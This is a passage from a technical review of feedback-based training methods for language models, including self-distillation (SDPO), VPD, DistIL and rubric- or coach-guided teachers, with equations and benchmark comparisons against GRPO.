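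Unlike self-distillation, MulFeRL keeps the feedback in the prompt when it trains the model on the new answers. By Song and colleagues' reasoning, this should do little to improve answers given without feedback, but Li and colleagues found large gains on them. This may be partly because the answer format has a slot for feedback at the start of the model's reasoning, which the model can fill itself when nobody supplies any.

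With GPT-4o as the critic and Qwen2.5-7B as the learner, MulFeRL averaged 46.26% on the same eight benchmarks, compared with 42.83% for Critique-GRPO and 39.58% for GRPO. Critique prediction scored 39.13%, so Song and colleagues' second method brought no gain on this model. Li and colleagues did not test self-distillation from second answers. They then used a different learner, Qwen3-4B, which scored 61.24% with GRPO, and varied the critic:

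| Critic for Qwen3-4B | Critique prediction | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.42% | 58.18% | 61.32% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 59.74% | 61.35% | 65.62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.36% | 62.12% | 66.84% |
| GPT-4o | 62.78% | 63.65% | 68.36% |

When the learner's own starting model wrote the feedback, critique prediction did worse than GRPO, and Critique-GRPO did about the same as GRPO. MulFeRL kept 4.4 points of its 7.1-point advantage, and those 4.4 points can't have come from a stronger model. The Critique-GRPO result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that self-critiques worked. Their learner was twice as large and reasoned at length before answering, so it may have been a better critic.

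Li and colleagues also ran the kind of baseline that the RLTF experiments lacked. They used GPT-4o for ordinary distillation, spending about as much on it as was spent for MulFeRL. Qwen3-4B reached 66.22% and Qwen2.5-7B reached 44.11%, and both models made roughly 70% of the gain over GRPO that they made with MulFeRL. Distillation also beat Critique-GRPO and critique prediction with GPT-4o's feedback. The comparison doesn't equalise the cost of training, which is higher for MulFeRL because of its repeated attempts. A developer with access to a much stronger model should therefore try training on its solutions before paying for its critiques.

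## Training a model to match itself after reading feedback

Unlike the self-distillation method of Song and colleagues, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) present in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, doesn't need a second answer from the policy. The policy answers once and receives feedback, such as an error message from running its code. A copy of the policy with the feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher. It computes new probabilities for the same answer, and training moves the policy towards them.

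The loss is the reverse KL divergence, summed over the tokens of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. "Stopgrad" means the update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

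The resulting update has the same form as GRPO's, except that every possible next token $v$ has its own advantage:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

These advantages don't depend on differences in reward, so SDPO can learn from a group in which every answer failed. It also takes only slightly longer per step than GRPO, because scoring existing text is much faster than writing new text.

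### One line of code through an update

In one example, Qwen3-8B has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its answer ends with `return list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n because Python's `range` stops just before its second value. The feedback is "Don't include n", which makes the line wrong.

The teacher is unlikely to give `return list(range(1, n` a much lower probability than the policy does, since a corrected line would start the same way. The next token determines whether the function includes n. A `+` continues the old line, while a closing bracket ends the range at n − 1. Suppose the policy gives `+` a probability of 0.9 and the bracket 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The advantages are log(0.2/0.9), or −1.5, for `+` and log(0.8/0.1), or 2.1, for the bracket. A gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores behind these two probabilities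 would lower `+` from 0.90 to about 0.83. Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that affect other tokens too.

In the example, the teacher's predictions differed from the policy's at only a few tokens, and these differences located the problem even though the teacher was given no corrected code. GRPO would have penalised every token equally.

### Results against GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The feedback names the error, the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers. Fine-tuning on the teacher's own successful answers, which is closer to the previous section's methods, gave 42.7%.

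The policy trained on the same 131 problems it was tested on, and only half of the final tests for each problem were new. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly a policy can master a fixed set of problems than of how well it would solve new ones.

Part of the gain comes from the feedback itself and part from having a signal for every token. With its advantages averaged into a single number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. SDPO's improvement over GRPO was small for the smallest Qwen3 model, and a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

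Another experiment trained the model on one problem at a time, while the model was trying to solve it. Nine of the problems were so hard that 64 independent attempts would find a solution less than 3% of the time. The model can't learn from a right-or-wrong reward until its first success, but SDPO can update the weights after every batch of failures. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as independent sampling to reach a 22% probability of finding a solution. After 2,750 attempts, the probability was 53.2% for SDPO and 41.5% for independent sampling.

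A third method kept the error messages in the model's prompt as a long conversation, and reached only 35.6%. It received the same kind of feedback, so SDPO's advantage probably comes from storing the feedback in the weights. The conversation filled the prompt after about 1,000 attempts, and its oldest messages had to be dropped. At the start, the teacher could rarely solve these problems either, so it must have recognised poor choices without knowing a solution. The test is small, though, and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

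### Error messages and correct answers

SDPO's feedback on code did not consist only of error messages. If another attempt in the same group had solved the problem, the teacher could see that solution as well. Hübotter and colleagues tested the two kinds of feedback separately in a shorter training run:

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Teacher's accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy after training |
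|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct answer by the policy | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the policy's first attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Program output alone did not reach the 41.2% that GRPO achieved in its longer run. Adding program output to correct answers hardly changed the teacher's accuracy but raised the policy's by almost six points. This may be because correct answers are available only for problems that the policy already solves sometimes, while error messages also help with the rest.

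On science questions and tool use, the teacher saw only the policy's own correct answers. SDPO averaged 70.2% across two models, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Chemistry accounts for about 90% of this difference. With Olmo3-7B, chemistry accuracy was 80.0% for SDPO and 56.7% for GRPO. On biology, SDPO scored about three points lower than GRPO with both models.

### Critiques from a judge

Hübotter and colleagues list a judge's evaluation as a possible kind of feedback but did not test one. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested critiques on the same kind of science questions. When the model being trained chose a wrong answer, it reread its attempt with the letter of the correct option. It then wrote two or three sentences about the misunderstanding, under instructions not to simply state the answer.

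Li and colleagues also changed the training. In SDPO, nothing directly teaches the teacher to make good use of feedback. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), trains this skill by giving each answer a score:

$$\tilde{r} = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x, f)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for the whole answer, $\pi$ is the policy's and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if the feedback makes the answer more likely. VPD trains the teacher to give correct answers high scores and wrong answers low ones. The policy then learns from the improved teacher as in SDPO. The teacher and the policy share the same weights and differ only in their prompts. There is one teacher update for every five policy updates, and training takes 30% to 55% longer than SDPO.

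The table gives average accuracy on biology, chemistry, materials science and physics:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.81% | 73.11% |
| SDPO with the policy's correct answers | 66.34% | 74.44% |
| SDPO with self-critiques | 67.53% | 74.87% |
| VPD with the policy's correct answers | 74.34% | 77.15% |
| VPD with self-critiques | 72.01% | 78.14% |

A critique was about as useful to SDPO as a correct answer. But SDPO with critiques beat GRPO by only 1.8 points on the larger model and trailed it by 2.3 points on the smaller one. VPD scored 3.27 points higher than SDPO on Qwen3-8B without needing a better critic, because it trains the teacher, a step that also uses information about which answers were right.

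The critic had access to the correct option, so the model did not produce the critiques unaided. On a multiple-choice question, the letter of the correct option is the whole answer. No version of the experiment gave the teacher the letter without an explanation, so we don't know how much the explanation added.

Li and colleagues also repeated the LiveCodeBench test, with feedback from programs. VPD reached 49.62%, SDPO 47.33% and GRPO 45.61%. SDPO led GRPO by 1.7 points in their runs, compared with 7.6 points in the original experiment, mostly because GRPO scored higher than it had originally.

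### The same solution in a different form

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) kept the training method the same and changed what the teacher read. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on 282 maths problems that it seldom solved. In one version the teacher read a reference solution, and in the other it read feedback from QwQ-32B, a larger model that had seen the reference solution and the policy's answer. This critic copied the policy's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one, and finished the solution in the policy's own notation.

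Both versions gave the teacher a complete solution, but only the critic's followed the policy's own approach. The test had 30 new problems, with 12 answers to each:

| Training | Correct answers | Problems where the most common answer was right | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Self-distillation, reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
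| Self-distillation, step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

On the 30 test problems, the critique beat the reference solution by 19 of 360 answers, or four of 30 majority votes. Kara and Ersoy also used these problems to pick the best point in training separately for each method and measure. The small test set and this selection make the size of the advantage uncertain, but their analysis of individual tokens offers a good explanation for why the critique helps more.

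Suppose the policy correctly multiplies each ingredient in the catering recipe by 12.5, while the reference solution works out the amount per guest and multiplies by 150. The quantities are the same, but a teacher that has read the reference will assign higher probability to different words almost everywhere. In one of Kara and Ersoy's examples, the reference solution led to negative advantages throughout an entirely correct answer. The critique gave positive advantages to correct steps and concentrated the negative ones around the mistake.

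The effect depended on what the critic copied. When it confirmed that an answer was correct without repeating it, the teacher again penalised the correct tokens. When it quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher became more likely to write the wrong step. Kara and Ersoy suggest this is because language models tend to repeat sequences that appear in their prompts. This explanation fits the last row of Hübotter and colleagues' feedback table, where showing the teacher the first attempt lowered the policy's accuracy by almost four points. A critique that quotes the error may be easier for a person to follow, but it can be worse for this kind of training.

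Tailored feedback takes a lot of compute because the critic has to write it anew for every answer, whereas one reference solution works for any number of answers to the same problem.

### When a better teacher lowers the reward

SDPO relies on the teacher answering better than the policy. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that even if the teacher earns a higher average reward, a small step towards it under the reverse KL divergence can lower the policy's reward.

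Their counterexample has one prompt and three possible answers. The last two columns show how a small step changes the policy's probabilities under reverse KL and under the loss that Agrawal and colleagues propose instead:

| Answer | Reward | Policy | Teacher | Reverse KL step | Proposed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.0128 | +0.0250 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.0643 | −0.0400 |
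| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.0515 | +0.0150 |
| Average reward | | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.0194 | +0.0050 |

The reverse KL step follows this formula, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) = \pi(a) - \eta\, \pi(a)\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_T(a)} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)\right).$$

The divergence, which is the average log-ratio, is 0.768. The policy is nine times as likely as the teacher to give the mediocre answer, a log-ratio of 2.2, so the update sharply reduces that answer's probability. Most of the lost probability goes to the bad answer, because its log-ratio of −0.26 is below the average and the update multiplies the difference by the answer's current probability of 0.50. The excellent answer has a lower log-ratio, −1.8, but gains little because its current probability is only 0.05.

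If the teacher stayed fixed, more steps like this would eventually bring the policy to the teacher's probabilities and its higher reward, so the drop in reward in this example would be temporary. But SDPO's teacher changes along with the policy, so recovery isn't guaranteed.

The proposed loss is the forward cross-entropy, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the policy's:

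$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[-\sum_t \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

For a small step in the three-answer example, this moves the policy in a straight line towards the teacher, so each probability changes by $\eta(\pi_T - \pi)$. The bad answer still becomes slightly more likely, but the excellent one gains more. The expected reward rises by $\eta$ times the difference between the teacher's expected reward and the policy's, or 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

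The general guarantee has several conditions. The teacher must have a higher average reward than the policy. The update must be a small natural-gradient step, which measures distance by how much the policy's probabilities change, not its weights. The proof also assumes that the partial answers on which the teacher and policy are compared stay fixed, although in practice they change as the policy learns. Finally, a single change to the policy's weights must be able to move it towards the teacher in every situation at once. Agrawal and colleagues call this a mild condition for expressive models. It's more demanding when the teacher has seen the answer to each problem and the policy hasn't.

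They also object that SDPO's update compares probabilities at each token but ignores how an early token affects later disagreements with the teacher. Their method, DistIL, includes those later disagreements. They illustrate the problem with a two-step example that uses the reverse KL divergence, not DistIL's own loss. An update that counts later disagreements teaches the policy to avoid a first choice that leads to them, and the reward rises from 1/3 to 2/5. With the token-by-token update, it stays at 1/3. However, the example places the reward on one of the other first choices. If the reward were on the choice that leads to disagreement, counting later disagreements would lower it to 1/5, so avoiding disagreement helps only if the disagreements come from bad decisions.

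DistIL did better than SDPO in most experiments. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 76.1% on science questions after five hours of training, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the three methods scored 48.2%, 46.7% and 40.5%, respectively. In a materials science test, the forward cross-entropy without the part about later disagreements did clearly worse than the full method. Because the guarantee doesn't cover that part, the guarantee can't explain the whole improvement.

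### Losing useful doubt

In one practical case, from maths, a better teacher made a worse student. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 problems it found difficult. On its own, the model solved 30% and wrote about 13,000 tokens per answer, including 182 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in its prompt, it solved 98% and wrote about 1,900 tokens per answer, including only 9 such words.

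A model has no reason to doubt its reasoning when it has read the solution, but it may need those doubts to catch mistakes when it hasn't. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 correct answers it had written with solutions in its prompt, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct answers written without help lowered it only to 51.0%. Both sets contained only correct answers, so the difference must come from how the model reached them.

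SDPO had a similar effect. When the teacher saw full solutions, training on a broad set of about 14,000 maths problems lowered AIME performance by about 40%, while GRPO slightly improved it. Removing the long reasoning from the solutions reduced the drop, but the model was still worse than before training. Updating the teacher during training made the drop larger, because a more confident policy becomes a more confident teacher. For code, however, Hübotter and colleagues found that a slowly updated teacher worked slightly better than a fixed one.

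To test whether the loss of words expressing doubt contributed to SDPO's drop in accuracy, Kim and colleagues penalised ten of these words during ordinary GRPO training. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. An earlier paper by the same group, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), found that fine-tuning the same model on its own reasoning without expressions of uncertainty lowered its AIME accuracy from 50% to 30%.

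Hübotter and colleagues counted shorter reasoning as an advantage. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait", and answered incorrectly, while the SDPO model answered correctly in 764. Kim and colleagues attribute the different results to how varied the tasks were. The chemistry questions came in only six main types, and the LiveCodeBench test used the same problems as training. A model can learn a short, confident routine for familiar problems, but doubt is more useful on new ones. In their own tests, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 maths problems but fell behind GRPO with 512.

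Self-distillation has had mixed results on mathematical reasoning. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 738 very hard problems with reference solutions, and SDPO raised its 2024 AIME score from 75.9% to 76.9%. But they reported the best result from the first 100 steps, which can hide a later decline. Li and colleagues found that SDPO's performance collapsed on maths, and that training the teacher only delayed the collapse. GRPO did best on maths in their tests, scoring 83.8% on MATH500. It also did best when they started from a pretrained model that had not learned to follow instructions. On science questions, such a model averaged 74.49% with GRPO and 63.95% with VPD, while its accuracy quickly fell to zero with SDPO.

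Kim and colleagues tested solutions, not critiques. A critique that only points out a mistake gives the teacher less information than a full solution does, so it should suppress less doubt. Kara and Ersoy's critiques would be riskier because they include a finished solution.

### Use in a commercial coding model

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports training its 2026 model Composer 2.5 this way. When the model makes a specific mistake, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point in the record of the task and uses the model with the hint as the teacher. Cursor says it does this because a reward for the whole task doesn't reliably show which decision went wrong. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) adds that the method avoids the cost of running a larger teacher.

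These hints are short and apply to one place, much like the targeted corrections that worked best for Kara and Ersoy. They supplement reinforcement learning. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5 also received rewards for success, brevity and elegance. Cursor built it from the open model Kimi 2.5, with further pretraining on code. Its performance therefore shows that feedback-conditioned distillation can be part of successful training, but not how much the hints contributed.

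## One feedback model used as judge and as coach

The feedback-conditioned teachers described so far worked on code, science and maths, where each task had a correct answer or a test to pass. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary chatbot requests, such as writing a chapter for a travel guide. They trained one copy of a policy on a feedback model's scores and another on its advice. Both used the same rubrics, which makes the comparison between judging and coaching unusually direct.

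### From an answer to general advice

Ye and colleagues call their method Experiential Learning. The policy first answers a prompt without seeing the rubric. The coach assesses the answer against the rubric and writes general advice for similar tasks. Training uses only this advice and discards the rest of the assessment, including the score. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original policy, then receives the prompt and the advice, and is told to use the advice to solve the problem. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of the policy's own answer.

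For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and advice $e$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t \,\|\, q_t^{e}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in $y$, $p_t$ stands for the policy's probabilities at token $t$, and $q_t^{e}$ stands for the teacher's, which also depend on the advice. Training lowers the average of this loss over many prompts and answers.

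This is the reverse KL loss from the first section, except that the added context depends on the answer. The policy generates eight answers to each prompt, and each answer gets its own advice.

In one example, a user wants a disclaimer for a mental wellness app. The rubric requires a clear statement that the app doesn't replace clinical care, a recommendation to seek professional help, a limit on liability and plain language. The policy writes a sensible 195-word disclaimer, and the coach draws five pieces of advice from it. One is to state what a service does not do before describing what it does. Another is to follow each limitation with directions to where the user can find that help. Some of the advice, such as using plain language, repeats the rubric. But the last piece, to close with an offer to adapt the text to other platforms or tones, has no basis in the rubric. It may be a useful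 courtesy, or just a habit that model graders reward.

General advice leaves the teacher to work out the answer. In the catering example, the advice to divide the number of guests by the recipe's yield doesn't include the result, 12.5. If the teacher gets the division wrong, the policy learns the wrong number. But the same advice also applies to the next recipe, while a critique that only supplied 12.5 would not. Coaches don't always give general advice. In another published example, about a fictional dialogue, the coach mostly praises the answer for respecting the character's emotions.

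### The bandwidth argument

Ye and colleagues argue that advice teaches more than a score because it can contain far more information. A rating from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so it can convey at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. For 1,024 tokens of advice from a vocabulary of 150,000, the limit is

$$1024 \times \log_2(150{,}000) \approx 1024 \times 17.2 \approx 17{,}600 \text{ bits},$$

or more than 5,000 times as much. A reward model that returned a 16-bit number instead of a rating would still have less than a thousandth of that capacity.

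They add that this figure is the most the text could encode and doesn't measure how much a policy can use. A page of random tokens would reach the limit without teaching anything, and good advice falls below it because many of its words are predictable. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review *Rich Feedback Outperforms Scalar Rewards on Open-Ended Tasks* also treats the figure as a heuristic, and describes the paper's main contribution as a practical way to keep information that a score discards.

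The amount of text is a poor guide to its value. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that had read a complete reference solution with teachers that had read only the final answer, and the results were within 0.2 points of each other. An experiment by Ye and colleagues also suggests that a bit of advice and a bit of reward are not equally useful, which counts against a simple reading of the bandwidth argument. They had the coach pick one of nine fixed directives, such as a request for more depth and detail, or give no advice. These ten options have a capacity of 3.3 bits, the same as a rating, but the directives raised a small policy's score by only 1.5 points, while the ratings raised it by 2.9.

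The argument is most convincing when ratings tie. If a judge gives all eight answers in a group the top rating, GRPO gets no training signal from them, but a coach can still write different advice about each.

### A toy test of coarse rewards

To isolate this effect, Ye and colleagues built a small simulation without any language model. The policy is just a set of probabilities for 200 tokens, and the feedback model has an ideal distribution $p^*$ that it wants the policy to match. In the version that represents judging, the policy samples a token $y$ and receives a reward rounded to one of $L$ levels:

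$$r(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{p^*(y)}{\max_{y'} p^*(y')}\,(L-1) + 0.5 \right\rfloor.$$

Reinforcement learning then raises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities. In the coaching version, the policy directly minimises its reverse KL divergence from $p^*$.

When $p^*$ only separates right tokens from wrong ones, two levels of reward are enough, and both policies end up close to $p^*$. The researchers then used five levels of reward and an ideal distribution with two smooth peaks. The coached policy reproduced the peaks, but the judged policy turned them into a series of flat steps.

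The reason is easy to derive. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy for the judged version is

$$\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

so any two tokens with the same reward get the same probability. With five levels, every token that is at least 87.5% as likely as the most likely one gets the top reward of 4. The policy can't learn which of these the feedback model likes best.

The simulation makes coaching look better than it could be in practice, because the coached policy has direct access to $p^*$, as if the advice had conveyed the coach's preferences perfectly. The staircase comes from rounding the reward, not from using a single number. With an unrounded reward of $\log p^*(y)$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula above would give exactly $p^*$. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't prove a limit on all scalar rewards.

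### Results against the judge

For the real experiment, Ye and colleagues took 7,500 requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The policies were Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and the feedback model was either a frozen copy of the policy or GPT-4o. As the judge, the feedback model rated each answer for GRPO.

GPT-4o graded all the results, using a rubric for the 250 new WildChat prompts. The other four benchmarks were not part of training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often the policy's answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's, WildBench gives a preference score from −100 to 100 against the same model, and Creative Writing is scored out of 100.

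| Policy | Training | WildChat | AlpacaEval | WildBench | Arena-Hard | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 78.1 | 34.5 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 73.8 |
| | Judged by itself | 79.2 | 37.3 | 18.4 | 30.5 | 74.3 |
| | Coached by itself | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 | 31.0 | 76.0 |
| | Judged by GPT-4o | 80.4 | 38.2 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 74.4 |
| | Coached by GPT-4o | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
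| OLMo-3-7B | None | 75.7 | 43.6 | 39.0 | 21.8 | 78.7 |
| | Judged by itself | 76.0 | 45.9 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |
| | Coached by itself | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 26.2 | 78.8 |
| | Judged by GPT-4o | 76.8 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 77.8 |
| | Coached by GPT-4o | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 | 25.1 | 78.0 |

The coached policy scored higher than the policy trained with the judge in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The policy trained with the judge scored higher for Qwen3-8B on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the feedback model, 38.2 to 37.4, and the two tied on Creative Writing when OLMo-3-7B was its own feedback model. With GPT-4o as the feedback model, both methods left OLMo-3-7B slightly worse at creative writing than before training.

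The lead was between 0.3 and 1.4 points on WildChat and between 2.8 and 5.9 on WildBench, whose scale is twice as wide. It also held for OLMo-3-7B, where it was generally larger. This is reassuring, since Qwen models are known to improve on some benchmarks even when the training signal is random. For that reason, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematical reasoning, recommends repeating any such result on a model from another family.

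Replacing each policy's own advice with GPT-4o's raised both policies' WildChat scores but lowered six of their eight scores on the other benchmarks. GPT-4o also wrote the WildChat rubrics, so its advice may have suited that benchmark especially well. A policy can gain from coaching itself, at least when another model supplies the rubrics.

### Updating the teacher

In these results, the teacher was always the original policy. Ye and colleagues also tried replacing it with the current policy after each of the three passes through the data. They measured side effects with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

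| Training of Qwen3-8B | WildChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 83.5 |
| Judged | 79.2 | 81.3 |
| Coached, original teacher | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Coached, updated teacher | 80.7 | 74.9 |
| Coached, updated teacher and general prompts | 80.7 | 79.9 |

Updating the teacher raised the WildChat score by 0.7 points but lowered the IFEval score by 8.2. A frozen teacher keeps pulling the policy back towards its original behaviour, whereas an updated one reinforces any forgetting that has already happened. Kim and colleagues saw a similar loop on maths, where a more confident policy became a more confident teacher. To reduce the loss, Ye and colleagues mixed in one general prompt for every four WildChat prompts, using the original model without any advice as the teacher for the general prompts. This recovered 5 of the 8.2 points, but the policy still followed instructions less well than the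 one trained by the judge.

With the original teacher, coaching hardly changed the IFEval score, while judging lowered it by 2.2 points. The main results don't include this advantage of coaching.

### How much the coach adds to the rubric

A coach's advice combines the rubric's requirements with observations about the answer. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues varied the text in the teacher's prompt. In this experiment, the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, and Qwen3-4B was the judge or coach.

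| What the policy learned from | WildChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| One of the fixed directives | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The judge's score | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The rubric, with no critique | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| The coach's general advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

A teacher given only the rubric raised the WildChat score by 3.3 points, about 87% of the 3.8-point gain from a teacher given the coach's advice. The rubric was the same for all eight answers to a prompt and contained no information about any of them, yet it improved the policy slightly more than the judge's ratings did. The full critique, which discussed the answer, improved the policy slightly less than the rubric alone.

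The coach made a bigger difference on IFEval, where its advice beat the bare rubric by 3.2 points. Ye and colleagues suggest that rubrics and critiques make the teacher behave as if it were evaluating an answer instead of solving a problem, and that the policy learns this behavior. When they showed the teacher the policy's answer as well as the full critique, training broke down within a few steps. In this experiment, then, rewriting a critique as general advice mainly avoided side effects and improved performance on the task itself only slightly.

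Half a point is also hard to distinguish from chance. If the WildChat score is the average rating multiplied by ten, a lead of 0.5 means one answer in 20 received one more point out of ten. The coach was also more than twice the size of the policy, so its advice may have included things the policy didn't know, whereas the teacher that read the rubric was no larger than the policy.

Two other studies from 2026 trained policies with rubrics as the teacher's only extra information. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) built on the observation that models answer far better when they can read the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B met 33% of a medical test's weighted criteria without the rubric in its prompt and 78% with it. Training on a teacher that could read the rubric gave the student about a fifth of this kind of improvement in medicine and a ninth in science.

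The rubric teacher still matched GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Averaged over four policies and two benchmarks, the gain in medicine was 6.1 points with the rubric teacher and 5.9 with GRPO. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5 points. Rezaei and colleagues call this parity because repeated runs of one of their experiments varied by about 0.4 points. Training with the rubric teacher required no judge calls, while GRPO made about a million in medicine and 1.6 million in science.

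Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, found a small advantage for the rubric teacher. On six benchmarks, mostly in science, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.6 after training with a rubric teacher, 69.6 after GRPO with a judge that used rubrics, and 65.9 before training. They then gave the teacher worse rubrics:

| Rubric in the teacher's prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 65.9 |
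| The same generic rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| A rubric for a different question | 70.0 |
| Half of the right rubric | 70.2 |
| The right rubric | 70.6 |

Rubrics for the wrong questions produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points. Gu and colleagues think the teacher made up for bad rubrics by consulting the reference answer, but they describe a method in which the teacher sees only the question and the rubric. Perhaps almost any list of quality criteria prompts the model to answer more carefully, and training mostly passes on this general carefulness. In one of their examples, the untrained model used 9,294 tokens on a simple gas-pressure problem, repeatedly reconsidering a constant, while the trained model used 2,896.

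Ye and colleagues did not run this control. They could easily add it by giving the teacher advice the coach wrote about a different prompt. Robert and Qader list a comparison with random information among the checks that any self-distillation result needs. The outcome matters more for Experiential Learning than for most methods because its advice is deliberately general. If advice about disclaimers also helped with a prompt about recipes, the policy would be learning little from the coach's critiques of its answers.

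Generic rubrics work much less well for judges. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the kind of reward that Ye and colleagues used for their judge. It found that a fixed list of criteria did worse than a rubric for each prompt, because the fixed list missed what each question required. A judge needs to know what to look for to tell better answers from worse ones, while a teacher only has to be somewhat better than the policy.

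### Rubric teachers against stronger judges

Distillation on its own did less well in two studies from October 2026. *RELAY* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Distillation from a frozen teacher that had the rubric scored lower than GRPO in all four combinations of model size and subject. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model as the teacher, but distillation still did worse than GRPO on health and research questions, although it did better on a set of technical ones.

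The judges in these studies were stronger than those in the experiments where rubric teachers did well. The table gives the rubric teacher's lead over GRPO, in points out of 100:

| Study | Judge used in training | Lead of the rubric teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | +0.4 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | +0.2 in medicine, +0.4 in science |
| Gu and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | +1.0 |
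| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | −5.1 to −2.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | −10.1 to +5.4 |
| Rezaei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B only | gpt-oss-120b | +0.1 in medicine, −3.3 in science |

The studies differ in their policies, tasks and graders, so most of these rows aren't strictly comparable. But Rezaei and colleagues changed only the judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b raised GRPO's science score from 36.3 to 39.2, compared with 35.9 for the rubric teacher. A better judge gives GRPO better scores to learn from, but it doesn't change a teacher that reads only the rubric.

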